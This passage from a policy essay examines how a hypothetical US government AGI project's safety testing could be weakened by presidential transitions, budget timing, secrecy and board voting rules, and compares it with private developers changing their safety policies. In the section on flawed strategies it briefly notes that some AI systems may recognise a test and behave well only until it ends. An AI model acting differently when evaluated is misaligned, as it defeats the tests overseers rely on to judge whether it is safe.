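The testers would probably leave over the following weeks. Many testers at a project less than two years old could still be on probation, like the employees dismissed from the nuclear weapons agency in 2025. The department could also end the testing contract, which covers 70 of the 100 testers. Some of the rest might take jobs at AI companies before anyone dismissed them.

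The project's total budget would not change at first, because Congress would have set it before the new president took office. But if Congress had provided the $3 billion as a single sum, the project's new leaders could move most of the testing money to training. They might have to notify the appropriations committees, but the cut to testing would not show in the total budget.

The new president's first budget request would be due on February 5, 2029, for the fiscal year starting that October. If Congress relied on stopgap laws for the average of 118 days, the first regular appropriation would arrive around January 27, 2030, about a year after the inauguration. The wait was almost exactly as long after the last transition. Congress could hold hearings or pass a separate law in the meantime, but the president could veto that law more easily than a bill that funds much of the government.

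AI could change a great deal in that year. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, based on how long those tasks would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, put the doubling time at roughly four months, which would mean about an eightfold increase between the inauguration and the appropriation. Even if the length doubled about every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, it would more than triple.

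The trend may not continue until 2029, and METR considers its current measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. Task length is also only a rough guide to danger. But progress could also be faster than the trend. The workshop described in the Washington Examiner considered an automated researcher that would make ten years of progress in one. If the project had built such a system by the inauguration, Congress would be funding tests designed for AI a decade out of date.

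A statute could make delays during that year hold back training runs instead of safety checks. Suppose Congress had required four of the board's five members to approve each large training run, and had given testing its own money, which had no expiry date and could not be spent on training. The president could still dismiss the board on the first day, but no large run could then start until the Senate confirmed replacements. The president could also leave testers' jobs empty, so the statute would not guarantee good tests.

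### If AGI arrives before the next president

A project that finished within one presidency would not face a change of administration. Aschenbrenner's forecast implies that this is possible, and the optimistic forecasters cited in the Washington Examiner expect AGI in late 2027 or 2028. In November 2026, Meta's AI chief, Alexander Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, said Congress had "maybe a year" to act.

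These forecasts could be right, but a project founded in 2027 would have less than two years to hire staff, build its tests and finish the work. Even a 50 percent chance of finishing before the next president took office would only halve the risk that the new president reversed its strategy.

A project that finished building AGI before a change of administration would still need its safety strategy. Several of Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints come after training, when the project decides what a system may do and which computers it may use. A president who inherited a finished AGI could give it access to weapons or power grids without training anything new. The most dangerous decisions could therefore be made by someone who had no part in writing the rules.

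Trying to finish before January 2029 could also lead the project to shorten its tests, as the 2004 deadline did in missile defense.

### Support from both parties

Security programs often keep their funding when a new president takes office. Naval Reactors and missile defense both did. Fear of China could give an AGI project similar support, making outright cancellation less likely.

But a project can keep its political support and still lose its safety rules. Missile defense kept its budget while its test standards fell. Politicians already disagree publicly about AI safety. Trump rejected guardrails in September 2026, while Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A president who agreed with Ansari might stop the project, while one who agreed with Trump might continue it without its safety thresholds.

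The safety strategy would be more secure if some of the people who most wanted AGI also wanted the tests. Military commanders might want both, because they would have to rely on the system, as Navy crews rely on their reactors.

### Secrecy

An AGI project would need to keep many secrets. Aschenbrenner expects researchers to work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, because anyone who copied the system's weights would have the system. Secrecy might also protect a safety strategy from political opponents, who would find it harder to attack rules they had never seen.

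The same secrecy would make it easier to weaken the rules. If a new administration raised a threshold, the public and most members of Congress might not know. Testers who objected would risk prosecution if they took their evidence to a newspaper. Chessen and Martell object that secret development concentrates power in a few hands, and their objection is especially strong here.

The project could publish much of what outsiders need to know while revealing little of use to a spy, including how many testers it employed, how many board seats were empty, and how often the board had voted to proceed. It could also tell the congressional intelligence committees within a few days of changing a threshold. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Department's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and that the law requires public versions with sensitive material removed. Twice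 a year might be too slow for AGI, but this kind of reporting could work with shorter deadlines.

### A stable strategy could be the wrong one

A strategy written in 2027 would almost certainly contain mistakes. Hastings-Woodhouse describes the science of testing AI as immature and wants the project to review its thresholds regularly. Some systems may also recognize a test and behave well only until it ends.

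Voters could correct some mistakes by electing a more careful president, but elections come on fixed dates. If tests reveal a danger in March 2029, the project should be able to respond before the 2032 election.

Hastings-Woodhouse separates the risk team from the managers, which suggests a compromise. She cites a 1983 National Research Council report that distinguished describing a risk from deciding what to do about it. A new president might openly accept a 2 percent risk where the previous administration had accepted 1 percent, but should not be able to make the risk team report a 2 percent estimate as 1 percent.

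The voting rules could also make safety rules easier to tighten than to loosen. A simple majority of the board could add a test or lower a threshold, while loosening either would require four votes and a written explanation to Congress. This would sometimes keep a useless test in place for months. If a rival country were close to building AGI, the delay could be dangerous, so the board would need a fast way to consider such cases. I would still err towards making rules harder to loosen, because a project can recover from an unnecessary delay more easily than from losing control of its system.

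### Private developers also change their rules

Leaving AGI to private companies would avoid presidential transitions, but companies can change their safety rules at any time. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing AI safely, let it lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. In February 2026, with no election or change of chief executive beforehand, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

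Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single government project could hold to one set of thresholds because it would not have to compete with other American companies. This is an advantage, but the project would still be racing China. She warns that officials could exaggerate a rival's progress. Some Manhattan Project scientists later thought this had happened with Germany's bomb program. A new administration that believed it was losing could loosen the project's rules, as a company might if it believed it was falling behind a competitor.

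The number of developers also matters. Suppose five companies and a state project each have a 20 percent chance of weakening their rules over the same period. If the companies decide independently, there is about a 67 percent chance that at least one of them weakens its rules (1 − 0.8⁵), but almost no chance that all five do. The single project is therefore safer if one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, while the five companies are better if the world mainly needs one careful developer to show that safer methods work. Competition weakens the case for five companies, because when one loosens its rules, the others have a reason to follow.

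A state project would also give one person a great deal of power. Aschenbrenner trusts the government's long-tested checks more than a company's board, and notes that special governance arrangements at AI companies collapsed at their first test. But American presidents already have sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and War on the Rocks reports that most Americans are uncomfortable with that. With AGI, the president could have similar control over the system and the people who judge whether it is safe, and would pass that control to a successor within eight years.
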